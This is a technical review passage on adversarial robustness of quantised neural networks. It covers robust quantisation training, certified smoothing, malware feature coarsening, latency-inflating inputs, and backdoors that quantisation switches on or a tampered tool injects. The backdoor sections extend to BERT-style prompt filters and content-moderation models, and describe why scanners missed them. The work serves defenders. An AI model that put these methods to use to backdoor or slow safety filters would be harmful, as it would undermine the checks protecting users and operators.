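They tested the combinations on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet20, using the same number of bits for weights and activations. For post-training quantisation they used PWLQ, which makes the grid finer where values are common. For quantisation-aware training they used PACT, which learns where to clip the activations. Fine-tuning an existing network took 60 epochs (passes over the data), and training from random weights took 200. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The last column shows results from the same training without rounding.

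| Starting weights | Quantisation | 4 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Post-training | 87.91% / 0.02% | 91.98% / 0.00% | 92.15% / 0.00% |
| Robust | Post-training | 76.16% / 47.84% | 76.95% / 46.58% | 77.06% / 46.43% |
| Robust | Quantisation-aware, unaltered images | 88.95% / 0.10% | 90.48% / 0.03% | 90.93% / 0.00% |
| Random | Quantisation-aware, attacked images | 72.17% / 45.83% | 74.41% / 46.79% | 76.30% / 46.83% |
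| Ordinary | Quantisation-aware, attacked images | 64.95% / 50.29% | 67.23% / 36.89% | 70.65% / 41.25% |
| Robust | Quantisation-aware, attacked images | 76.18% / 48.48% | 77.41% / 47.36% | 77.46% / 46.34% |

In the third row, quantisation-aware training on unaltered images raised the robust network's accuracy to about 90% but eliminated its robustness. Rounding did not cause this loss, because the full-precision network also lost its robustness. An engineer who checked only unaltered inputs would see accuracy improve by more than 13 points at 8 bits and might well deploy the model.

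Quantising the robust network after training kept its robustness at 4 bits and above. Adding attacks to quantisation-aware training gave at most 0.8 points more robust accuracy than quantising after training, and took much more computation.

The table is weaker evidence on how the number of bits affects robustness. Li and colleagues write that the converted robust network becomes less robust with fewer bits, but their figures rise slightly, from 46.43% to 47.84%. The jump to 50.29% in the fifth row is more surprising, since the same training gave 37.14% at 6 bits. These results come from PGD alone, so gradient masking could explain the jump. At 2 bits, only ordinary quantisation-aware training from random weights converged, so the study doesn't show how to train a robust 2-bit detector.

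Li and colleagues found that, for networks without robust training, fewer bits helped against weak attacks. At a budget of 1/255, rounding the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under PGD by 33.47 points, while rounding only the weights raised it by 7.31. Masking would produce the same pattern, because it comes from rounded activations. Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet results at a tiny PGD budget also fit this pattern, although Li and colleagues list Xiao and colleagues' benchmark among the studies where fewer bits made models less robust.

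They also tried robust transfer learning, in which a quantised network learns to imitate a robust full-precision one. This method needs less computation and no attacks during quantisation. At 6 bits the quantised network reached 48.50% robust accuracy, and 47.93% when it learned from only 1% of the training images, so the method could suit a team with few labelled attacks. At 4 bits, however, training on 1% of the images cut accuracy on unaltered images to 66.89%. The quantised network also had to start from robust weights. At 8 bits, starting from ordinary weights gave a robust accuracy of only 18.52%.

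### Two later checks

In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) found the same loss of robustness in a different network. Their robust ResNet-18, converted to INT8 after training, kept 58.08% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning it on unaltered images raised its accuracy on those images from 85.64% to 90.75% but cut its accuracy on attacked images to 3.98%. The result therefore does not depend on ResNet20 or PACT.

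In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, a model trained with attacks during quantisation-aware training kept 68.6% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255), compared with 62.85% for a robust model quantised after training and 74.53% in full precision. The gap between the two quantised models mostly reflects ordinary accuracy lost in this conversion. The converted model was already 6.5 points less accurate than the quantisation-aware one on unaltered images, and the attack lowered the accuracy of each by only two or three points.

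The attack also looks weak. A quantisation-aware model with no robust training kept 52.64% accuracy under it, while Li and colleagues' equivalent model kept none. Gradient masking is a likely reason, and testing with adversarial inputs transferred from another model would have been a useful check.

### A few epochs of fine-tuning after quantisation

Thorsteinsson and colleagues propose the reverse order, converting an ordinary model to INT8 first and then fine-tuning it on attacked images for three epochs. The fine-tuning still has to account for rounding, so in practice it is a short run of the loop described above, starting from a finished model.

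| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | PGD, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, INT8 | 88.23% | 0.09% |
| Ordinary, INT8, then adversarial fine-tuning | 84.21% | 60.03% |
| Robust, full precision | 85.72% | 57.22% |
| Robust, INT8, no fine-tuning | 85.64% | 58.08% |

Three epochs of fine-tuning gave the INT8 model about as much robustness as full adversarial training. This took around 10 minutes, compared with 118 for full training and 14 for fine-tuning an uncompressed model. Ordinary accuracy fell by four points. A team that has an INT8 detector but no robust original model could try this quickly.

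The results are much worse under stronger attacks. Thorsteinsson and colleagues tested larger networks with two gradient attacks from the AutoAttack set. On CIFAR-10, a quantised Wide ResNet kept 20.77% accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, and the fully trained original kept 19.99%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, both were below 1%. The two training methods gave similar results, but 20% accuracy under attack is still a poor defence. The CIFAR-10 figures are also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 17.09% and 15.89% for what appear to be the same two models.

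They also compared conversion with quantisation-aware training for robust models, fine-tuning both on attacked images. At INT8 on CIFAR-10, conversion gave slightly higher robust accuracy (57.23% against 55.38%). At INT4, quantisation-aware training helped ResNet-18 keep its robustness but failed completely on a smaller network with a simpler dataset.

### Training against one kind of change

Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to others. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* trained quantised networks on images with adversarial patches. Against the resulting 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10, patches like those in training succeeded 46.7% of the time, while patches with a different structure, size or precision succeeded 73.7%. A malware classifier trained only against padding could similarly fail when an attacker edits a file's import table.

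The paper's remedy, QADT-R, makes patches on the quantised model and picks a random bit-width from 2 to 32 at each training step. It lowered the two attack success rates to 24.2% and 26.7%, but reduced ordinary accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with normal quantisation-aware training. QADT-R also disturbs the gradients, which risks gradient masking, but most of the gain seems to come from other parts of the method. Leaving out the disturbance raised the success rate by 2.9 points at 8 bits, while leaving out the patches made on quantised models raised it by 10.3 points.

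### Attacks and hardware faults together

Small devices also have memory errors that flip stored bits. *RESQ* (Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary trained network and combines protection against these errors and against evasion in three stages.

The evasion stage does not use adversarial training. It strips the lowest k bits from each colour value and penalises the network if its raw scores g change:

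L = L_CE(x, y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g(x_q)‖²

L_CE is the ordinary loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and x_q is the stripped image. With k = 4, stripping turns a value of 157 into 144. The program adds a little random noise before stripping so the network doesn't adapt to exact boundaries.

In the fault stage, the program freezes the layers that mattered most in the evasion stage and trains the others while flipping random bits in their weights. In the last stage, it searches for a bit-width that meets targets for accuracy and reliability. It then stores the most significant bits of each weight three times, so that a majority vote can correct a bit if one copy flips.

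| Network and budget | PGD, ordinary quantised | PGD, *RESQ* |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 0.1 | 12.68% | 31.01% |
| VGG-11, 0.1 | 12.28% | 27.57% |
| EfficientNet-B0, 0.001 | 46.57% | 83.55% |
| Swin-Tiny, 0.0005 | 28.03% | 27.52% |

The framework helped the three convolutional networks but not Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Its protection against faults was more impressive. At the highest error rate, ResNet-18 kept 74.71% accuracy, compared with 9.99% without the framework. The evasion stage made ResNet-18 more sensitive to faults, but the fault stage improved its resistance to both faults and FGSM.

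The effect on ordinary accuracy is unclear because two tables conflict. One shows ResNet-18 falling from 92.82% to 91.69%, and the other reverses the two figures. The first table also shows larger losses, such as Swin-Tiny falling from 85.30% to 73.12%.

All five attacks (FGSM, PGD and three close relatives) use the model's gradient, and Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues report no transferred, score-based or decision-based attacks. Their ordinary ResNet-18 still had 12.68% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Li and colleagues' ordinary network had already fallen to zero accuracy at a third of that budget, so the PGD attack on the ResNet-18 may have been weak, unless the two studies scale pixel values differently.

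Training a deepfake detector to ignore the lowest bits could harm it, because faint traces of forgery may be in those bits. The same training probably helps a traffic detector little, since an attacker's changes to traffic need not be small.

### A guarantee instead of a test

Every result so far depends on the attack used. Certified robustness avoids this dependence with a proof that no change to the input up to a certain size can alter the verdict. Hiding a model's gradient does not help to certify it.

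Randomised smoothing is one way to get the guarantee. The software makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common verdict. If p is a cautious lower estimate of the share of votes for the winning class, no change with a total size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Total size means the square root of the summed squared changes, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32 when colour values run from 0 to 1. The attacker could then change one value by 81 levels out of 255, or a hundred values by 8 each, without changing the verdict.

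The usual noise is continuous and needs floating-point arithmetic, which some small processors lack. Rounding the noise would introduce errors that the proof does not cover. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, instead draw the noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each allowed value k a probability proportional to

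exp(−k² / 2σ²)

Adding this noise to an integer input gives another integer. The device looks up values of the inverse distribution function in a table prepared in advance, so it never needs floating-point numbers. The INT8 network also needs quantisation-aware training on noisy images, or it will misclassify the noisy copies.

To certify one CIFAR-10 image, Lin, Lou and colleagues ran the quantised model 100 times to pick the most likely class and another 100,000 times to estimate p. They chose a cautious estimate, so that the chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1%, and the method abstained if the estimate was not above one half. The quantised model's certified accuracy was close to the floating-point model's.

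On a desktop processor, this took 55.8 seconds per image in INT8 and 194.4 seconds in full precision, a speed-up of about 3.5 times. Each run took roughly 0.56 ms in INT8 and 1.94 ms in full precision. The quantised detector can therefore cast three votes in the time the original takes for a single run, but is slower than the original if it casts four or more.

A defender could certify a test set in advance and use fewer votes in service, but every verdict would still need several runs because the guarantee covers only the voting detector. The INT8 botnet detector of Wasswa and colleagues takes 4.1 µs per record, so it could run 24 times within a limit of 100 µs per flow. At the same level of confidence, 24 unanimous votes would certify a radius of about 0.67σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000. Adding more noise increases the radius but makes the detector less accurate.

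The guarantee also covers only small numerical changes, so heavy padding of a file may go far outside any radius the method can certify.

### Coarsening the inputs instead of the model

A defender can also round the input features instead of quantising the model. Rounding removes small changes before they reach the model, but it does not make the model smaller or faster. In the related case of Coutinho and colleagues' weightless networks, coarser input codes made evasion harder.

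Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, apply the idea to malware. They used 800,000 samples from the EMBER dataset, each with 2,381 features, and a neural network running in 16-bit floating point. The software runs the network ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the scores vary. It rounds the features to 8 bits if the scores agree, 6 bits if they vary somewhat, and 4 bits if they vary a lot:

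Q(x) = round(x / 2⁸⁻ᵇ) · 2⁸⁻ᵇ

Quantising to 4 bits changes a value of 100 to 96. For uncertain files, a separate model also scores the file using features that are supposed to be harder to manipulate, such as counts of byte values, and the software blends the two scores.

| Defence | Accuracy | Malware detected | Average attack success | Reported running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 93.0% | 72.3% | 1.0× |
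| Adaptive rounding only | 90.8% | Not given | 44.5% | 1.30× |
| Rounding and second model | 91.0% | 93.0% | 34.4% | 1.76× |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 91.8% | 28.6% | 10.0× |

The full defence limited the success rate of the five main attacks to between 31.2% and 37.2%. Adversarial training did better on average, but Chaudhary and Doppalpudi reject it because of the extra computation they say it needs at run time. This is hard to believe, because adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its size, so a verdict should take as long as before. In their survey of earlier work, they report that adversarial training makes the training phase 8 to 12 times longer, and they seem to have applied this increase to every verdict. Without that error, adversarial training would need less computation at run time than the full defence and be harder to evade, but would lose 1.2 points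 of detection.

The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the model and the defence. The attack used to test this case relied on the straight-through estimator to get past the rounding and averaged over the random runs. It succeeded 31.5% of the time, less often than the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack at 37.2%. Knowing the defence should not make an attacker worse, so the informed attack was probably too weak. It was limited to 50 queries, while the score-based Square attack had 5,000. The range of 31 to 37% is therefore better read as a minimum for an informed attacker's success rate.

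The detector's false-positive rate is also a problem. If half of the test files were benign, 91.0% accuracy and 93.0% detection imply that it flagged about 11% of the benign files, far above the 1% or 0.1% that a deployed scanner needs. Its resistance to evasion could be different at a usable threshold. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also checked whether altered files kept a valid structure. They found that 24.9% passed the checks and evaded the detector, but passing does not prove that the malware still works.

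### What has reached security data

| Method | Quantises the model | Tested on | Evidence of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training before or during quantisation (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Images | PGD |
| Fine-tuning after quantisation (Thorsteinsson and colleagues) | Yes | Images | PGD and two stronger gradient attacks |
| Patch training with random bit-widths (*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*) | Yes | Images | Patches, including unfamiliar ones |
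| *RESQ* (Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues) | Yes | Images, including traffic signs | Five gradient attacks |
| Integer smoothing (Lin, Lou and colleagues) | Yes | Images | Proof for small changes |
| Input coarsening (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi) | No | Malware features | Gradient, score-based and decision-based attacks |

To adversarially train a quantised malware or traffic detector, an engineer would have to replace PGD in the training loop with a search over edits that an attacker can actually make, such as padding a packet or adding a section to a file. Each edit may require extracting the features again, which is much slower than a gradient step, so this search is probably most practical during the short fine-tuning that Thorsteinsson and colleagues propose. For a deepfake detector, the loop can use PGD unchanged.

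## Attacks that quantisation itself makes possible

Quantisation can give a model two problems that it did not have at full precision and that an evasion test does not reveal. The first is inputs that the model classifies correctly but slowly. The second is a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen verdict whenever the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger.

### Inputs that cause extra slow arithmetic

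LLM.int8(), a quantisation method built into Hugging Face's software, uses both INT8 and 16-bit floating point. Each layer receives its activations as a grid, with a row for each word or image patch and a column for each feature. If any value in a column is larger than a threshold, usually 6, the software multiplies that whole column in 16-bit floating point. It multiplies the other columns in INT8 and adds the results. This preserves accuracy because large values don't increase the INT8 step size, and it saves time as long as few columns contain them.

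Some quantised models compute mostly in 8-bit but switch to slower 16-bit arithmetic for any column of a layer's input that contains an unusually large value. An attacker can alter an input so that many more columns need 16-bit arithmetic, which slows the model down. Baras, Zolfi and colleagues (2023) tested this attack in *QuantAttack* on two image classifiers, ViT and DeiT, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They also tried to keep each image's label unchanged, so that a monitor looking for odd verdicts would not detect the attack, and succeeded for about 90% of images.

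| Model | Columns in 16-bit arithmetic | Processing time | Memory | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 237 → 3,990 | 20.1 → 21.9 ms (+8.8%) | +17.2% | +6.9% |
| DeiT | 1,521 → 8,094 | 28.1 → 30.6 ms (+9.0%) | +29.1% | +5.5% |

On ViT, the attack produced nearly 17 times as many slow columns but increased the time by only 9%. It reached only the last three of the network's twelve blocks, because a rescaling step in the earlier blocks kept the activations below the threshold. When Baras and colleagues allowed changes so large that the images looked like noise, time rose by 25% and memory use by 70%. Those figures may be more relevant to security, since an attacker who only wants to slow a detector down may not care how the input looks.

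The effect on other models was smaller. Processing time rose by 4.9% and 3.4% for two object detectors, 1.4% for a speech recogniser and 0.2% for an image captioner. Baras and colleagues reused the attack settings from the image classifiers, so an attack tuned to each model might slow it more. They did not test a security detector.

One altered input can also affect other users' inputs in the same batch. LLM.int8() stacks the inputs in a batch, so a large value in one input switches that whole column to 16-bit arithmetic for all of them. A single altered image raised memory use by 11.7% in a batch of two and by 3.5% in a batch of 16.

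The attacker needs to know roughly which model is running. Images made on ViT did not measurably change DeiT's speed, or vice versa, but images made on both models together slowed each by at least 7%.

### When a delay lets traffic through

Two extra milliseconds are harmless if the detector has spare capacity. Suppose instead that a filter can check 1,000 messages a second and receives 950. If altered messages make it 9% slower, its capacity falls to about 917, and the queue grows by 33 messages every second. After a minute, a new message waits about two seconds. The attacker would have to send most of the messages to cause this, unless batching spreads the slowdown to other senders' messages.

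A time limit stops the queue from growing, but the operator then has to decide what to do with messages that exceed it. If the filter lets them through unchecked, an attacker can evade it by slowing it down. If it blocks them, the attacker can shut out legitimate users. A better option may be to pass them to a small backup model whose running time doesn't depend on the values in the input.

Static quantisation uses the same number format for every input, so it should avoid the problem, although Baras and colleagues argue this without timing a static model. They call LLM.int8() "dynamic", but the dynamic quantisation in prompt filters such as edge-guard only recalculates the step sizes. It doesn't switch formats, so it should avoid the problem too. O'Cuill and colleagues' network-card detector takes three clock cycles whatever the packets contain.

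Static formats have a different weakness, because they clip large values. When Baras and colleagues no longer required the attack to preserve the predicted label, it reduced ViT's accuracy to 10% under two static methods and 26% under LLM.int8(). However, the attacker has to target the format in use. According to the supplement to *QuantAttack*, images made against LLM.int8() left the static versions with 84% and 87% accuracy.

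An engineer who keeps LLM.int8() can cap the share of columns that go to 16-bit arithmetic and clip the large values in the rest. In the supplement's tests, a 5% cap reduced the number of 16-bit columns on attacked images from about 4,000 to 503. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 80.89% to 80.86%. The tests don't show whether the extra clipping makes evasion easier.

The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that attacks of this type cannot push a network beyond its maximum energy use. For LLM.int8(), the worst case is roughly the time needed to process every column in 16 bits. An engineer can estimate this time by setting the threshold close to zero and timing the detector. If the detector still meets its deadline with time to spare, this attack is not a serious threat to it.

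### Backdoors that rounding switches on

Quantising a model rounds its weights, and the rounding errors usually have little combined effect. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu et al., 2021) showed that someone who trains a model can make these errors add up to a chosen change in behaviour. The model behaves normally until its user quantises it.

The table shows how often a small white square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image (the trigger) produced the attacker's chosen label. About 10% of the images already belong to that class, so a rate near 10% means the backdoor is inactive.

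| Network | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |

ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 93.3% to 91.4% at 8 bits, which a user could easily mistake for normal rounding loss. The attack failed on VGG16 at 8 bits, where the rounding errors are smaller.

Changing the quantisation method was an unreliable defence. The ResNet18 backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time at 8 bits under two methods that handle outliers differently. A third method cut its success to 25%, but only with activation clipping on. Adding random noise to the weights hardly helped.

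Fine-tuning the whole network on a small part of the training data removed the backdoor. Retraining only the last layer did not remove a related attack, which destroys a model's accuracy when the user quantises it. A team that builds a detector by adding a new final layer to a downloaded model could therefore still be exposed to this attack.

### Backdoors that the quantisation tool adds

Quantisation can also add a backdoor to a clean full-precision model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, studied a tampered quantisation tool that plants the backdoor by choosing whether to round some weights up or down. Every stored value is still one of the two grid points nearest the original weight, so the file looks normal. The tool needs only the calibration set that the user supplies.

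| Model and task | Accuracy, normal INT8 | Accuracy, tampered INT8 | Trigger works, INT8 | Trigger works, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.10% | 88.94% | 35.10% | 87.77% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91.13% | 90.49% | 61.31% | 99.87% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97.53% | 97.21% | 99.22% | 99.99% |
| BERT, film reviews | 85.88% | 85.07% | 99.16% | 100% |

Eight-bit rounding gives the tool less room to change the model, which partly protected the two convolutional networks but not the transformers. The BERT result is the most worrying for security, because prompt filters such as edge-guard are transformers of a similar design. Chen and colleagues did not test a security detector, but in an attack on one, the trigger could be a phrase that the attacker adds to every malicious prompt.

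### Why backdoor scanners found nothing in INT8 models

*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested whether existing defences could find an ordinary backdoor, one already active at full precision, after the model was quantised. Five defences detected no backdoors in INT8 models, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

This evidence is narrow. The study covers one basic attack (a white square of 3 by 3 pixels), one network design and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. Four of the five defences had already failed at full precision with their standard settings, so the result depends on the fifth, Neural Cleanse. It found the backdoors in both full-precision models but in neither INT8 model. With simulated 4-bit weights, it found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model.

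Neural Cleanse uses gradients to search for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign any image to a given class. It raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small pattern. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the backdoored class needed a pattern of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. On the INT8 model, the size was 27.9 for every class, so none stood out.

Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding making the search harder. A missing gradient is a simpler explanation. The PyTorch function they used normally converts fully connected layers but not convolutions, so it probably rounded only the last layer of the network. This would explain why accuracy and attack success were the same in INT8 as at full precision, to one decimal place. The converted layer normally passes no gradient back, so the search would have been guided only by its bias towards small patterns,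 which is the same for every class.

If so, the scanner failed for the same reason as a gradient attack on a masked model, and the backdoor was no better hidden. Chen and colleagues' results support this reading. Neural Cleanse flagged seven of the nine quantised image classifiers that their tool had tampered with, but missed all nine once they adapted the triggers to avoid it.

### Checking where a quantised model came from

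The first check is to scan the full-precision parent, where gradients are available, as Pandey and Ye recommend. This can find an ordinary backdoor, which may survive quantisation. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports that a backdoor in ShieldGemma 2, a content-moderation model, worked every time at both 8 and 4 bits. Quantisation removed the backdoor from other moderation models but ruined them, and one then labelled every input as safe.

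The defender should then quantise the parent with a trusted tool instead of downloading a finished INT8 file. If a supplier provides the file, the defender can convert the parent with the same settings and compare the stored integers. With a step of 0.01 and ordinary rounding, a weight of 0.374 should be stored as 37. If many weights like this are rounded up instead, someone may have chosen the rounding. Chen and colleagues suggested a similar comparison but did not test it. Some legitimate methods also depart from ordinary rounding to preserve accuracy, so the defender needs to know which method the supplier used. The defender cannot check an INT8 file this way if its parent is unpublished.

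Comparing weights does not expose a parent model that an attacker prepared in advance, because the quantised weights are correctly rounded from the parent's. The defender also has to compare the two versions' decisions, after ruling out the saturation fault that disabled edge-guard on older processors. The defender should count changed decisions separately for each type of attack. In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, accuracy on a single class fell from 98.9% to zero at 8 bits, while overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 83.2%. In a malware classifier, that class could be one family of malware.

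This comparison will not reveal a secret trigger, because the test inputs don't contain it. If the defender does not trust the parent's source, it is safest to change the weights before quantising, for example by fine-tuning the whole model. If the parent was trained to resist evasion, the fine-tuning data has to include attacked inputs. Otherwise fine-tuning may remove that resistance, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

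Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, offer a cheaper method that needs no retraining. They quantise the weights W once, measure how far each one moved, and shift the originals the opposite way before quantising again:

W′ = W − α · (Q(W) − W)

Here Q(W) is the rounded weights and α sets the size of the correction. With a step of 0.01 and α = 1, a weight of 0.374 becomes 0.378 and rounds to 0.38 instead of 0.37. A weight of 0.371 becomes 0.372 and still rounds to 0.37. The correction therefore changes the rounding of weights near the midpoint between two grid values, which disturbs the pattern of errors the attacker relied on.

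On an 8-bit VGG13 prepared with Hong and colleagues' attack, the new defence cut the trigger's success rate from 96.62% to 0.26%, while an earlier defence called EFRAP left it at 47.48%. EFRAP did better on MobileNetV2, where the rate was 1.32%, compared with 5.18% for the new defence. The new defence does not protect against a tampered quantisation tool.

Yang and colleagues may also have had an advantage that a real defender lacks. Their procedure picks the value of α with the lowest attack success among those that keep accuracy high enough, which requires examples of the trigger. *ReQOR* (2026), which deals with similar backdoors in language models, instead assumes a defender who has both versions of the model and a small set of harmless inputs, and who must choose every setting without seeing whether the attack still works.
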